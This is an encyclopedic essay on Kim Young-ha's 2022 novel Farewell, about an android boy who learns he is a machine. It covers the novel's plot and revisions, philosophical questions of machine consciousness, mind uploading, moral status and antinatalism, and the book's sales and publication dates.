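# Kim Young-ha's novel Farewell (작별인사, 2022): an android boy learns he is a machine

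## The story and its two versions

*Farewell* (작별인사, *Jakbyeol insa*) is a 2022 novel by the South Korean writer Kim Young-ha. Its narrator, Cheol, grows up believing he is a human boy, but he is a humanoid, a machine built to look and behave like a person. He goes from a sheltered home to a prison camp, lives for a time as a mind without a body, and dies in a second body. Lee, in *Film Adaptation of Kim Young-ha's Novel 'Farewell'*, calls it Kim's first science fiction novel. The Korean title means a parting greeting, and booksellers translate it differently. Hanbooks, for example, lists the Korean edition under the title *Goodbye*.

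Kim, born in 1968, debuted in 1995 with the short story "Reflections in the Mirror". His earlier novels often deal with identity and death. The main character of *I Have the Right to Destroy Myself* (1996) makes a living by helping people kill themselves, and the narrator of *Memoir of a Murderer* (2013) is an old killer who is losing his memory.

Kim Young-ha's *Farewell* first appeared in February 2020 as a short version for subscribers to Millie's Library, a Korean e-book service. Kim then rewrote the book at nearly double the length, and that version went on general sale in spring 2022. The plot described here is from the 2022 version.

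### Humanoids, clones and registration

The story takes place in the near future, when people and machines have already grown more alike. Many people have chips in their brains that connect them to computers. Others have replaced severed limbs with artificial ones and can jump to great heights or lift heavy loads with ease. Hansung University's *독서클럽 모임 보고서* (2024) quotes these details from page 69 of the Korean edition. It is the record of a reading group of four students and a professor who read the novel that spring.

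The novel also has humanoids that nobody can tell apart from people. The Hansung students asked whether a company had built them only to show off its technology, and they tied the question to page 85, so the novel evidently offers that motive somewhere near there. The motive may well apply to Cheol, whose father is a researcher at a famous IT company. *When AND How Does a Human Become Human?* (Çevik, 2024), a review of the Turkish edition, places the boy's home on an AI development campus.

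Unlike androids, clones in the novel are biological humans copied from other people. Seon, the girl who becomes Cheol's closest companion, is a clone made for her organs. She and Cheol have almost nothing in common physically, but somebody made each of them on purpose, and neither has a secure place among ordinary people.

A humanoid's safety depends on registration. Its owner enters it in an official record, and a humanoid with no entry can be captured and disposed of. The Hansung students disagreed about what the system most resembles. One compared it to pet registration, because the owner registers the humanoid and keeps the power to decide. Another thought it closer to South Korea's resident registration system for people, because a person outside that system can do almost nothing, whereas an unregistered dog lives much as before. The first comparison describes the legal position better,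 but the second is closer to what Cheol goes through, since he loses his whole life as he knew it because he isn't registered, and a boy who thinks he is human has no reason to suspect that he needs to be.

People in this world also have no settled way of talking about humanoids. One student noted two expressions for getting rid of one. The first, to sell it second-hand, is normally used for goods, and the second, the Korean word for dissolving an adoption, is used for children and animals.

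### The plot

The novel opens near the end of its story. Cheol lies in a birch forest looking up into the dark. His second body is about to fail, and he thinks his consciousness may go with it. Librairie Coréenne's *Farewell*, a bookshop page with extracts from the novel and a long commentary by its publisher, includes this first page. Scenes from his life are coming back to him in flashes. Earlier, when he had no body of his own and existed as what the novel calls "pure consciousness", he spent his days searching for records about himself and joining them to his memories. He always started from the morning a bird died.

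The reader knows from that page that the narrator will lose one body and be about to lose another, but the boy in the early chapters does not. Any suspense comes from how he reaches that point.

The first chapter describes the morning with the bird, which Cheol buries. He lives comfortably with his father and sees very little of the world. His father thinks little of schools, which he sees as places that mind children while their parents work. Page 17 raises a question about the true colour of the sky, which a boy with a learned father and a lot of time might puzzle over. Cheol knows that an outside exists, having watched geese come down from the north in winter and leave for Siberia in spring, but he assumes that for some reason he cannot go there. Looking back, he says his father tried to keep him germ-free, which left him with no immunity when the outside broke in. He does not hold this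 against his father, and supposes he thought it was for the best.

The break comes in the second chapter, which begins on page 23. Ten pages in, two speakers are still discussing whether the future is knowable and why anyone would bother to predict a sunset, which is chaotic but harmless. Then Cheol's captors take him away as an unregistered machine. Çevik writes that Cheol decides to give up his isolated life, but in the same review compares him to Dorothy in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, whom a storm carries off from home. Only the comparison fits the publisher's summary, in which the boy has no say.

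His captors put him in a camp, where for the first time he is among others who show raw emotion. The shock is both mental and physical. Seon calls a storehouse there a purgatory for humanoids. No rule governs how the inmates die; one Hansung student writes that they simply come to harm until they do. But Cheol also makes his first friends in the camp and feels for the first time that he belongs somewhere, because the others are outcasts like him.

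Seon arranges exchanges in the camp because, as she explains it, she can sense when somebody badly wants something and cannot turn away. Some of her customers complain that she has cheated them or demand refunds for faulty goods. Cheol's other friend is Min, a younger humanoid boy. According to the Hansung group, all three believe they are human, and in Seon's case this is biologically true. Cheol still believes it in the camp, so he learns he is a machine only after he has lost his home.

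The escape begins on page 101, less than a third of the way through the story. Cheol wants to go home, and his friends set out with him. Çevik compares this part of the book with Oz, because Min, Seon and a third figure, Dharma, accompany Cheol as the Scarecrow, the Tin Man and the Lion accompany Dorothy, and each story can be complete only once the traveller is home. The parallel fits the journey but not the ending, since Dorothy gets back to Kansas and Cheol's last view is of a birch forest.

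Dharma, a thinker who leads a community of machines, enters around page 137. He says the community's purpose is to reduce unnecessary suffering in the world. Seon argues with him over whether suffering has any meaning and whether it is better never to have been born. A trial follows in a chapter that starts on page 171.

In the chapters after the trial, Cheol loses his first body. His mind survives, connected to a computer server, and this is the bodiless existence he mentions on the first page. The chapter named for pure consciousness comes late in the book, on page 239. The next chapter returns to the father and the peace he comes to feel.

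The last chapter, "The Last Human", starts on page 271. Cheol now has his second body and lives in Siberia, where the geese of his childhood used to go. Seon is with him, and both sense that she does not have long to live. He says they were sometimes like a couple and sometimes like a mother and son, and that it did not matter to them which.

At night he goes out to look at the Milky Way and recites the second line of the *Thousand Character Classic*, the old Chinese primer from which generations of Korean children learned their characters. The line is about the sun and moon waxing and waning and the stars in their ranks. (The primer's first line calls the heavens dark and the earth yellow, which may be where the early question about the colour of the sky comes from.)

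He also reads aloud to Seon from *Anne of Green Gables*, one of the few storybooks in the basement where she lived when she was small. She asks him to repeat a passage in which Anne asks someone whether they have never imagined things being different from what they are. Seon thinks she has been doing that ever since she first read it, and that this may be how she survived.

Cheol stays where he is while the members of his community die or disappear one by one. His body develops faults, and he leaves them unrepaired. A gull sometimes comes in from the sea, settles, and looks at him without interest. One day, on the porch of his cabin, he becomes convinced that he is the last human-like being in the region. The story then returns to his death, which the first page has already described.

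This ending helps explain a puzzling remark in Çevik's review, that humanity may already be over when Cheol's story begins. The early chapters include living people, among them the ones who install chips in their heads. But Cheol tells the story from the forest, when, as far as he can see, nobody is left to hear it.

### From the 2020 version to the 2022 version

In 2019 Millie's Library, then a new service, commissioned a short novel from Kim for its members. He had not published a novel since *Memoir of a Murderer* six years earlier, and according to the publisher's commentary, the limited audience took some of the pressure off him. He wrote the book quickly, and subscribers received it in February 2020. It filled about 420 pages of Korean manuscript paper, which has 200 squares per page, one for each character, so the text was at most about 84,000 characters long.

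Kim presented *Farewell* to the press in Seoul on 20 February 2020. According to Park's *Author Kim Young-ha*, a subscription to Millie's Library cost 15,900 won a month and included access to some 50,000 e-books and a new printed novel every two months. *Farewell* was the third novel in the series. It would be available only through Millie's Library for three months, then go on sale in ordinary bookshops. Kim did not consider this strictly exclusive. He pointed out that Korean novelists had long published first in newspapers and magazines, where only the readers of those publications saw their work, and that he had done so himself with *Empire of Light* and *Quiz Show*.

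Kim said little about the book, at least in Park's account, which gives more room to a dispute over a literary prize. He called it a boy's coming-of-age story set in the near future. He said it was somewhat different from his earlier work, that he had enjoyed writing it in a spirit of adventure, and that he was not sure how readers would take it. He agreed with the publisher about the pressure. He thought writing for a members' service had let him be bolder, including in his choice of subject.

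The bookshop edition was planned for around May 2020, with minor corrections, but then the pandemic began. According to the publisher's account, carried by Librairie Coréenne, Kim sat down to touch up a light manuscript he had finished a few months earlier, found that it had become strange to him, and kept rewriting. He finished two years after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, by which time the manuscript had grown from 420 pages to about 800. The new version came out that spring. Seo's *Kim Young-ha's First Full-Length Novel in 9 Years, 'Goodbye' Ranks No. 1* places it on a bestseller list in the fourth week of April 2022, while Lee gives May as the month of release; advance orders might account for the difference.

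According to the publisher, the novel's subject changed completely between versions. The 2020 version was about what makes someone human and what separates humans from non-humans. The 2022 version is about whether life is worth continuing, how to relieve the suffering that fills the world, and how those born without choosing to be should live and die. Identity, once the main theme, became much less important. The publisher does not claim to know why. The pandemic may have caused the change, or something already present in the original idea may have grown during the long revision.

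Kim's description from February 2020 is compatible with the first half of the publisher's account. A coming-of-age story is about a young person finding out who he is, and when that person is a machine that takes itself for a boy, this is more or less the same as asking what separates humans from machines. Kim's reported remarks don't mention suffering or the worth of living, but they are so brief that this supports the publisher's account only slightly.

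"Changed completely" is harder to accept. According to the same commentary, the 2020 version now looks like a synopsis or draft of the later one, and a synopsis normally has the same story as the book. The older question of what makes a human human is also still in the 2022 text, stated outright in the passage on page 69 about brain chips and artificial limbs. When the five members of the Hansung University group each named their favorite discussion question, three chose that one or the closely related question of whether a humanoid can be called human.

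The Hansung group's record is limited as evidence because nearly all the passages they cite by page come from the first ninety pages, even in the weeks when they were reading the second half. It shows that the question of the boundary matters in the scenes at home and in the camp. It is weaker evidence about the final hundred pages, where Cheol loses his first body, Seon nears her death and the community dies out around him, and where one would expect to find the questions that the publisher calls new. The rewriting probably kept the old theme in the early chapters and put much of what it added after them.

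Kim's own account, in the author's note to the 2022 version, differs from the publisher's. When he reread the book soon after finishing it, he felt that what he had originally meant to write had only now come out whole. He does not describe it as a new book on a new subject. He had settled on the title almost at the last minute, and afterwards it seemed to him as if the title had made him rewrite the story until it fitted. He adds that it would have suited all the other novels he had published, too.

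## Consciousness, bodies and death

### Learning that he is a machine

When Cheol learns that he is a humanoid, very little about him changes. He remembers the same morning with the bird and the same geese flying over, and Seon is still his friend. He loses one false belief about himself, that he is human.

Cheol is more like Rachael in *Blade Runner*, who believes she is human until a detective tells her otherwise, than like Pinocchio. Çevik mentions the film and also compares Cheol to Pinocchio, claiming that both believe they are human before they finally become so. But Pinocchio knows he is a puppet and wants to be a boy. He gets his wish through a change of body, whereas Cheol learns a fact about the body he already has.

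Three friends in the camp think they are human, but only Seon is right. The two boys also feel human, so the feeling is no evidence either way, and it gives Seon no better grounds for her true belief than it gives Cheol for his false one.

Cheol can mistake himself for a human because nobody can tell by introspection what their mind runs on. Aristotle thought that the heart did the perceiving and the brain cooled the blood, and this error didn't stop him from reasoning very well. Cheol is similarly wrong about his material and his origin, but he can still be right about whether he is sad.

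Kim's fiction often features characters who turn out not to be who they thought they were. The publisher's commentary at Librairie Coréenne names two besides Cheol: Ki-young in *Empire of Light* and Byeong-su in *Memoir of a Murderer*. Byeong-su is mistaken about himself because his memory is failing, whereas Cheol wrongly concludes that he is human from memories that may all be accurate.

Cheol might have reason to doubt his memories too. One student in the Hansung University group remarked that a humanoid's memory would be easy to tamper with, because it is a machine, and that criminals could use this to defraud the family that owned it. That possibility may help explain why Cheol, when he later has no body, looks for records about himself first and then connects them with what he remembers. He has already been badly wrong about himself, so he might well want a second source.

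None of this shows that a machine can be conscious. A sceptic could accept every event in the story and still say that Cheol behaves like a grieving boy but feels nothing, which would make him what philosophers call a zombie. Kim doesn't answer this objection. Cheol tells the story in the first person, and on the first page he is already staring into the dark while his past goes off in his head like fireworks. Readers who accept that page accept that the narrator has experiences, so when he turns out to be a machine, they have accepted a conscious machine without having to decide whether one is possible. If Seon had narrated instead, readers would have had only Cheol's words and behaviour to judge by, as people do with each other, and the question would have stayed open.

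The novel assumes that Cheol has an inner life, which is a fair premise for fiction. His discovery that he is a machine therefore shows only that if a machine had an inner life like his, learning how it was built would take none of that life away.

### Replacing a person part by part

The passage on page 69 about brain chips and artificial limbs considers the boundary between human and machine by starting with a human. It raises the question of what grounds remain for calling a person human after artificial devices have replaced the arms and legs, the heart or lungs, or some or all of the brain.

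If a woman loses an arm and gets a stronger artificial one, nobody doubts that she is human or that she is the same woman. People attach a lot of feeling to the heart, but if hers then fails and a pump replaces it, she still knows her children and has the same debts, so it would be odd to say that she is gone.

Replacing the brain is a harder case. Suppose a chip replaces a small damaged region that she needs for speech. She wakes up, recognises her family and resumes the argument she was having before the operation. Her family would say she had recovered. Then suppose the surgeons replace the next region, and the next, until no living tissue is left. Each operation resembles the one before it, and there is no obvious point at which she stops being herself.

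The philosopher David Chalmers used a series like this in the 1990s to argue that experience would survive the replacement. Otherwise, he reasoned, it would have to fade or vanish while the patient went on sincerely reporting it in full, and it is hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind. Cheol is a rational person who is very wrong about himself, but he isn't a counterexample, because his mistake is about what he is made of, while Chalmers's patient would be mistaken about her own experience, such as whether she was in pain.

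The lack of a sharp line in the woman's case doesn't show that she is the same at the end as she was at the start, though. Noon is different from midnight even though no single minute turns day into night. Whether she is still human is also a separate question from whether she is still the same person. In the biological sense, she is no longer human once the last tissue has gone, and Seon, a clone, is far more human than she is. But she could still be the same person, with the same marriage and the same debts.

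The woman ends up like Cheol, except that he never went through the operations. Both now have an artificial body and brain. Anyone who calls her human but not him has to rely on the fact that she was born and he was built. Anyone who relies instead on how she thinks and feels has to count Cheol as human too. The comparison still has force even if one thinks the woman stopped being human somewhere along the way, because then the people in the novel who are putting chips in their heads have started on a process that could end with something like Cheol.

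The society in the novel seems to classify beings by origin. Its registration system covers humanoids, however human they look, but not the many people with chips and artificial limbs. Seon's body is entirely biological, but she is in the camp too, apparently because somebody made her for a purpose.

Kim doesn't clearly draw his own line between human and machine. The title of the last chapter, "The Last Human", could refer to Seon or to Cheol. If it refers to Seon, the last biological human Cheol lives with, Kim keeps the biological definition of a human to the end. If it refers to Cheol, who outlives her, Kim finally calls him human, as Cheol wrongly called himself as a boy. Cheol now describes himself only as "human-like".

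### A mind without a body

One of the Hansung students was willing to call Cheol human because of how he thinks, feels and lives, but only up to the scene where he connects his consciousness to a computer server. On this view, a human needs a body, but the body can be artificial.

In *트랜스휴먼의 정신업로딩에 대한 비판적 고찰*, a critical study of mind uploading in two films, Im Hyeon-su (2024) gives a reason why that might be right. Im traces the idea of uploading to a Western philosophical tradition, from Plato through Descartes, that separates reason from the body and ranks reason higher. On this view, the self is in the brain, and the body is a tool that one can replace or do without. Im rejects this, drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a person's existence takes place in the body, so nobody could be a subject first and have a body afterwards.

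Kim's plot contradicts the strong form of this view, since Cheol exists for a time as "pure consciousness". He can think, remember and search. But everything he reports doing in that state, at least on the first page, concerns the past.

In Siberia, where he has a body again, he goes outside at night and looks up. He reads aloud to somebody who asks him to read it again. A gull looks at him, which it could not do if he were on a server. None of these small things requires much intelligence, but they all require him to be in a particular place. The title of an earlier chapter, "The Machine's Time", suggests that time may also be different on a server. As a boy he could tell the season from the direction of the geese, which he could not do as a mind on a server with nothing overhead.

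The weaker form of Im's view fits the novel quite well. A mind can last without a body, but it experiences the present much less fully. Cheol's experience is limited evidence for this, because he had lived in a body first and knew what he was missing. A mind that had started on a server might not feel that anything was missing.

The chapter between "The Machine's Time" and "Pure Consciousness" runs about six pages. Librairie Coréenne gives its title as "Cat Becomes", presumably a slip for "Becoming a Cat". If Cheol is the one who becomes the cat, he leaves it out when he counts "One short life, two bodies" on the first page. He would then be counting only the bodies in which he could live as Cheol, since a cat's body would give him eyes and a physical location but would not let him read to Seon.

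The android thinks he has had two bodies but one life, so that the boy who buried the bird and the man-like figure in the forest are the same person. He presumably thinks this because he remembers being that boy.

Cheol's word is not enough to settle whether he survived. If he ended when his first body did and the server ran a perfect duplicate, the duplicate would also remember the bird, feel that it had come through something terrible, and believe it had lived one life in two bodies. Cheol has already been sincerely wrong about being human, based on memories and feelings that seemed to leave no room for doubt.

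The details of the transfer would matter here. The student who described the scene wrote that Cheol connects his consciousness to the server. If that is literally true, his mind may for a time have run partly in his body and partly outside it, much like the case of the woman whose brain the surgeons replaced one region at a time. If instead a machine read his memories and wrote them somewhere else, it could in principle have done so twice, and two Cheols would have woken up with an equal claim to be him. They could not both be him, because they would be two different people. One student's use of the word "connects" is weak evidence for deciding between these accounts.

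Another Hansung student proposed a test based on memory alone. Switching a humanoid off is not killing it, this student argued, but switching it off and wiping its memory is, because the one that starts up afterwards is a new individual. The first claim is convincing, because someone who can be switched on again has not died. Kim has a chapter called "The Switch in the Body", shortly before the ones about bodiless life, and a being with such a switch can be turned off without dying, which a human can't. By this test Cheol survived the loss of his first body, since his memories survived. But the test only identifies when somebody has been lost. It allows for two beings with the same memories, so it can't distinguish an original from a duplicate.

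For most purposes in the story, it makes no difference whether the Cheol in the second body is the original or a copy. He and Seon treat each other as friends. If he is a copy, he has inherited all the first Cheol's attachments and acts on them. The question matters only to the first Cheol, who never woke up again if the second is a copy.

### Cheol's death

Cheol's choice at the end is limited. In the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, he neglects repairs to his second body, but nobody offers him a third one or a place on a server. The technology exists in his world, since he has already been given a new body and has lived on a server. But somebody has to keep a server running, and by then the members of his community have died or disappeared.

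Leaving a fault unrepaired is also different from deciding to die. People put off seeing a doctor for years without wanting to die, and the faults may not be what finally brings Cheol down in the forest. But he clearly stops trying to keep going as long as he can.

He isn't sure what will happen, either. On the first page he thinks his consciousness will *perhaps* disappear along with the body. His doubt could be about whether anything of him remains elsewhere, or about whether a stored version would be him if somebody started it up.

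Readers have to infer Cheol's reasons mostly from what he does. The publisher's commentary describes meeting and parting, along with birth and death, as running through the whole book. This fits Cheol, who stays until everyone else has gone and then has nobody left to look after or read to. He may also want to die as Seon did. If he kept repairing himself forever, he would leave her behind in a way that a human companion, who would also die, would not.

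Kim makes the case for a finite life more through scenes than through argument. Before the first chapter, on page 7, he paraphrases a line from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher: soon you will forget everything, and soon everyone will forget you. Marcus was reminding himself not to chase fame. In the last chapter, Cheol and Seon both know that Seon's time is short, and they spend it on the Milky Way and on a page of *Anne of Green Gables* that they have already read. They don't try to do anything that will last. They would have less reason to read the page that evening if they had endless evenings.

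Cheol's earlier state seems to support this. He went over his past again and again when he was pure consciousness, with no body that could fail, but he paid attention to what was in front of him once he had such a body and a friend who was going to die. The chapter titles also seem to follow this path. The bookshop translates the title of the chapter just before "The Last Human" as "Fresh", but the Korean word is probably *sinseon*, which can also mean a Taoist immortal. If Kim intended that sense, the titles move from an immortal to a last human.

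As an argument, however, the comparison changes too many things at once. Cheol's time in Siberia was limited, but he also had a body and Seon beside him there, and he had neither of them on the server. To test the value of the limit, the comparison would need a Cheol with a sound body, a Seon who isn't dying and no end in sight. That Cheol might grow careless about the stars after a few centuries, but it seems at least as likely that he would go on enjoying them. When Cheol does let himself run down in the novel, he is alone, so his decision may be better evidence about loneliness than about how long a life should be.

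Bernard Williams made the best-known philosophical argument against living for ever in a 1973 essay about a woman who stays 42 for three hundred years. He argued that anyone who lived long enough would run out of things worth wanting and become unbearably bored. The argument is of little help to Cheol here, because he calls his own life short and nothing suggests that he has run out of things worth wanting.

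The strongest reply to the novel's case is that the android could have tried to go on, so his choice to accept death does not show that death is good for people who can't postpone it. They can't decide that they have seen enough, or wait until they have said goodbye to everyone.

Kim illustrates the reply through Seon, who still wants to hear a favourite passage again when she has little time left. Her short life makes those evenings precious to Cheol, but she would probably have been better off with more of them.

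Cheol doesn't say that people ought to die or tell anyone else to refuse repairs. He can be right to leave his second body unrepaired even if Seon was right to want more time. If he had little say in being preserved before, this may also be the first time that he, rather than his father or his captors, decides what happens to him.

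## Suffering, moral status and living together

### Records, purposes and owners

Cheol's captors seize him because a record has no entry for him. An entry would have shown that somebody owned him and might complain, but he would have minded being locked up just as much. If he has moral status, meaning that his interests count for their own sake, he has it whether or not he is in the record.

One student in the Hansung University group thought a registration number would help a family find a lost humanoid. But this would mainly benefit the family, much as a number plate helps a driver whose car has been stolen.

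Seon calls the camp's storehouse a purgatory for humanoids. The name is generous, because in Catholic teaching everyone in purgatory eventually reaches heaven. She may mean only that the inmates are stuck, since their society has thrown them out but hasn't switched them off.

This arrangement is hard to defend whether or not the humanoid inmates can feel. If they cannot, their captors could switch them off at once and reuse the parts. If they can, switching them off would be kinder than leaving them to be harmed until they break down, and releasing them would be kinder still.

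The Hansung students suggested other ways to handle disposal. One would treat humanoids as beings with selves, execute those guilty of crimes and let those with broken parts choose to die. Another wanted strict rules. A third thought the large number of unregistered inmates showed that coexistence was difficult. In that case, the student thought, humans came first and humanoids were machines for making human life comfortable. But the inmates were unregistered mostly because their owners or makers never filed an entry. Cheol was unregistered too, and he had lived peacefully with his father until strangers came for him.

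The fourth student argued that some disposal is unavoidable, because production would otherwise continue until there were too many humanoids. But the student took that production for granted. A society that can't look after its existing humanoids could build fewer, which would leave fewer to dispose of.

Seon is in the camp although her body is entirely human. A society that protected people because of their species would have to protect her, so this one can't be judging by species. It seems to judge by what somebody made her for. The professor in the Hansung group traced both clones and humanoids to ordinary wishes to live longer, to have someone do the housework, or to have someone to talk to. He compared the humanoid to the television and the robot vacuum cleaner.

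But the purpose a being was made for matters a great deal to the being itself. An owner who wants a companion can have one and treat it well, but one who wants a clone's heart can't get it without killing her.

The students discussed whether they would rather receive a clone's organ or an artificial one. One chose the artificial organ, expecting that legal transplants from clones would lead to overproduction of clones and disregard for their rights. Another thought a clone's organ would probably be safer because the genes match, but objected to making clones at all. A third could accept an organ that the clone would recover from losing, if she agreed, but found it shocking to take any other kind from somebody who can talk. The fourth asked what they would choose if the clone's organ were much cheaper.

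That last question may be the most realistic. Artificial limbs are common in the novel, and the passage on page 69 mentions artificial hearts and lungs. If those work, nobody needs Seon's organs to live, and the people who ordered her were saving money or buying a slightly better match.

Min's case is about attachment. Both expressions for getting rid of a humanoid, selling it second-hand and dissolving its adoption, fit him better than they fit his friends. A humanoid built as a small boy presumably goes to a household that wants a child, and the household may later change its mind. One student asked whether the two expressions were compatible, and hoped that finding the right one would help people agree on whether a humanoid is a living thing. They seem compatible, since people buy and sell dogs and also adopt them and give them back. Calling it a dissolved adoption implies that somebody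 once felt like a parent, but the boy loses his home either way.

His father's evident affection also did little to protect Cheol, who still ended up in the camp. An owner's love can make a humanoid's life pleasant while it lasts, but strangers with the power to confine him have no reason to share that love.

### The argument between Seon and Dharma

On page 152 Seon, who has been treated as a supply of organs, tells Dharma what she thinks conscious beings owe one another. In the extract at Librairie Coréenne, her case comes to roughly this:

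1. It is foolish to believe that one being can replace another, because nobody knows in advance who will do something truly meaningful.
2. Conscious beings do not choose to be born. It would be best not to be, but various causes force them into the universe.
3. While they are alive, they cannot avoid suffering.
4. Suffering may have no meaning, but it still makes sense to reduce the suffering that is unnecessary.
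5. Any being with consciousness and enough intelligence has a duty to reduce it.
6. This is why such beings try to understand the universe and to become more intelligent.

Dharma interrupts after the remark about replacement. He says that humans love the word "meaning" and always claim to find some in suffering, but he doubts that there is any. Seon grants only that suffering may be meaningless and goes on to the duty. Dharma claps his hands and agrees, telling her that his community is trying to reduce unnecessary suffering.

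Seon, the biological human of the two, says that not being born would be best, though a reader might expect her to defend life and Dharma, the machine, to argue against it. On page 152 they agree about the duty, and Dharma does not object to what she says about birth.

Seon and Dharma disagree about replacement. Seon thinks that losing a particular being is a loss even if another could take its place. Dharma disputes her reason because he doesn't see what the word "meaningful" adds. Without it, he can judge what happens to anyone by how much suffering it causes or prevents.

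He has a point about her reason. Nobody knows whether someone will do something wonderful or something dreadful. Most people never do anything a stranger would call truly meaningful, so it would be harsh to make their value depend on the chance that they will. Seon could have given the better reason that her friends in the camp want things of their own, and that a new humanoid with the same face would not be the one who wanted them.

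Seon's remark about replacement suggests that the argument concerns a particular individual. It is probably about whether to restart Min after he has been damaged. If so, her reasoning supports restarting him, because a substitute would not be Min. Dharma's doubts count against it, because a humanoid who is switched off suffers nothing, and restarting him would bring his suffering back.

Whether Dharma would be right depends on whether Min's memories have survived. If they have, restarting him is like waking a patient from a coma. He already has friends and had set out with them for Cheol's home, so he has wishes to consider, even though nobody can ask him about them. If his memories are gone, the restart is closer to a birth, and Seon's remark that it is best not to be born becomes an argument against restarting him. She could still want him back, but she would have to admit that she wanted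 it partly for her own sake.

### From less suffering to no births

Antinatalism is the view that it is better not to be born, or that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. Seon makes only the first claim. She does not say that makers or parents are wrong to create new beings, and she refers to "various reasons" for birth without blaming anyone.

Somebody is to blame for how Seon and Cheol came to exist. Somebody ordered Seon for her organs, and a company may have had humanoids like Cheol built to show off its technology. One can object to making beings for such purposes without thinking that every birth is a mistake, since parents may have a child by accident or because they want to love someone.

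Seon and Dharma agree on a duty to reduce *unnecessary* suffering, but that duty does not by itself imply that nobody should exist. "Unnecessary" can mean two things. In the ordinary sense, the pain of having a rotten tooth pulled is necessary because it prevents worse pain later. In a wider sense, it is unnecessary because a person who had never been born would have no teeth. Under the ordinary sense, the duty is compatible with many lives and requires the intelligent to improve them. All suffering is unnecessary only in the wider sense, and a person can accept the duty without accepting that sense.

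The conclusion also depends on ignoring whatever is good in a life, or giving it less weight. If Seon had never been born, she would have been spared the basement, the camp and an early death, but there would also have been no evenings of *Anne of Green Gables*. An antinatalist can answer that nobody would have missed those evenings, because Seon wouldn't have existed. But then nobody would have felt relieved about avoiding the camp either. Anyone who counts the absence of her pain as a gain and the absence of her pleasure as nothing has to explain the difference, which Seon doesn't try to do on page 152 and Dharma doesn't ask her to do.

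One defence is that suffering is more urgent. Most people would think it wrong to create a child certain to live in agony, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong not to create a happy one. This argument fits the clones well, since those who make a being like Seon know what they have planned for her. It is weaker for Cheol, whose early life was comfortable. The argument gives a reason to be careful about whom one creates, and perhaps to create nobody whose life is likely to be terrible.

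Someone can think it best never to be born and still think it bad to die. They can wish they had never begun a long and miserable life but not want to end it early, because by the time they can consider the question, they have friends and want to see what happens. Seon, who attributes her survival partly to her imagination, seems to be in this position. Near the end, she tells Cheol, "What you see can't be everything."

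The publisher's commentary at Librairie Coréenne calls the scene about not being born a logical mirror image of the message of Kim's debut, *I Have the Right to Destroy Myself* (1996). Welsh, in *Reading Kim Young-ha / 김영하*, describes the debut's tone as ironic and at times nihilistic. The comparison is partly right, since the debut's title asserts a right to leave life and Seon complains that nobody can refuse it at the start. But Seon concludes that because beings come into existence without choosing to, those who can help should help the others, rather than that anyone may choose to die.

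The duty she describes also gives intelligent beings a reason to stay alive. Animals suffer too, but a gull can't study the principles of the universe to learn how to suffer less. If every being capable of this duty disappeared, nobody would be left to relieve the animals' remaining pain. An antinatalist could reply that intelligent beings should stay until they have dealt with animal suffering, and then stop having successors. That position is consistent, but carrying it out could take a very long time.

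### The end of humanity and of the community

Dharma's aim concerns every being that can suffer. Humans matter to it both because they suffer and because they made Seon, Min and Cheol. He has good reason to want humans to stop breeding clones for organs and throwing humanoids into camps. If he also accepts what Seon says about birth, he may not think it a tragedy for humans to stop having children. This is an inference from his principles, whereas the aim he states to Seon is one a hospital could adopt.

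A duty to reduce suffering doesn't commit Dharma to violence either, since violence would cause enormous suffering. But the duty doesn't rule out every way of ending humanity. If somebody could end all human life instantly and painlessly, human suffering would end too, and a person who cared only about suffering would have no objection. Almost everyone would object, and Seon's claim about replacement helps explain why. Each person who died would be a loss, even if the death was painless. Dharma needs something like that claim, even though he dislikes her reason for it.

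Çevik writes that one of the novel's main questions is whether artificial intelligence will end humanity, and that only experience can answer it. He says the book may remind readers of films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in both of which machines wage war on people. He also writes that humanity may already have ended, but he gives no cause.

The known details of the ending suggest decline more than war. According to the publisher's commentary at Librairie Coréenne, characters throughout the book start to think about how their species will die out and how they themselves will die, which would be an odd description of people under attack. Cheol reports that the members of his community died or disappeared, and he doesn't mention an enemy. This is only indirect evidence about humans in general, since they may have died out long before, for other reasons.

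The human population might also shrink because people no longer know what to do with their lives. A passage around page 28 led the Hansung students to ask what humans would live for in a society with highly advanced AI. They were fairly cheerful, and thought people would find their reasons in family, hobbies, work and small pleasures. One of them later wondered whether AI ruling the world would be part of the natural order, and whether anyone should prevent it. That future doesn't look much like Cheol's life in Siberia, where he is a machine who outlives everyone around him but doesn't rule them.

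In the novel, made beings live together for a while. The publisher's commentary mentions a scene in which machines, clones, humanoids and non-human animals share a life, and compares it to *I Can Hear Your Voice*, Kim's novel about teenagers abandoned by society who escape on motorcycles. That list includes no ordinary humans, since the clones, though human in body, are there as outcasts. The novel is therefore better evidence that rejected beings can get along with each other than that they could get along with the people who rejected them.

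The community in Siberia, which may or may not be a continuation of Dharma's, doesn't last. Clones age, and humanoids wear out. One Hansung student pointed out that humanoids can't have offspring, so a group like this would have to build or take in new members to survive. It may have been unable to or may have chosen not to, but either way, Cheol's last years fairly show what happens when a population stops replacing itself. Nobody has to be killed and no new child has to suffer, but somebody has to be last, with no one to help when things go wrong. Anyone who wants to end suffering by ending births has to count the suffering in those years too.

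Çevik finds some hope in this. He reads Kim as suggesting that a being needs a story to become human, made up of experiences that others have shared and partly remember, and that there may be hope for humankind while there are stories to tell. In that sense something human survives in Cheol, who still knows an old Chinese primer and a Canadian children's book. But this survival is limited, because the people in a story don't live any longer when a humanoid remembers it, and Cheol himself is running down.

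Cheol's life with Seon is a better example of living together than anything their society managed. Neither of them owns the other, and it doesn't matter to them what kind of pair they are. But the arrangement relieves the loneliness of only two people, whereas Dharma wanted to relieve the world, and for Cheol it ends when she dies. Still, Seon always found meaning in helping particular people, even when her customers in the camp came back to demand refunds. When Cheol rereads the passage from *Anne* at her request, she tells him how good it is to hear it again, though she still believes that it would have been best not to be born.

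## Reception

### Sales, film rights and translations

*Farewell* sold well from the start and was first on the bestseller list of Yes24, a Korean online bookseller, in the fourth week of April 2022. According to Seo, Korean fiction in general sold well that month. Yes24's sales of Korean novels in the first twenty days of April were 35.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, and all five novels in its top twenty were by Korean writers.

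The book topped Yes24's April ranking before it was officially out. This was possible because Yes24 counts advance orders, which also put two comics on the list. *Veda*, a list of the novel's editions on the book-rating site Goodreads, dates the Korean hardcover to 2 May 2022, and Lee also gives May. Librairie Coréenne gives 5 September 2022, but its hardcover has the same ISBN and the same 308 pages, so that is probably the date of a later printing. The best-supported date for the first publication of the 2022 version is therefore 2 May.

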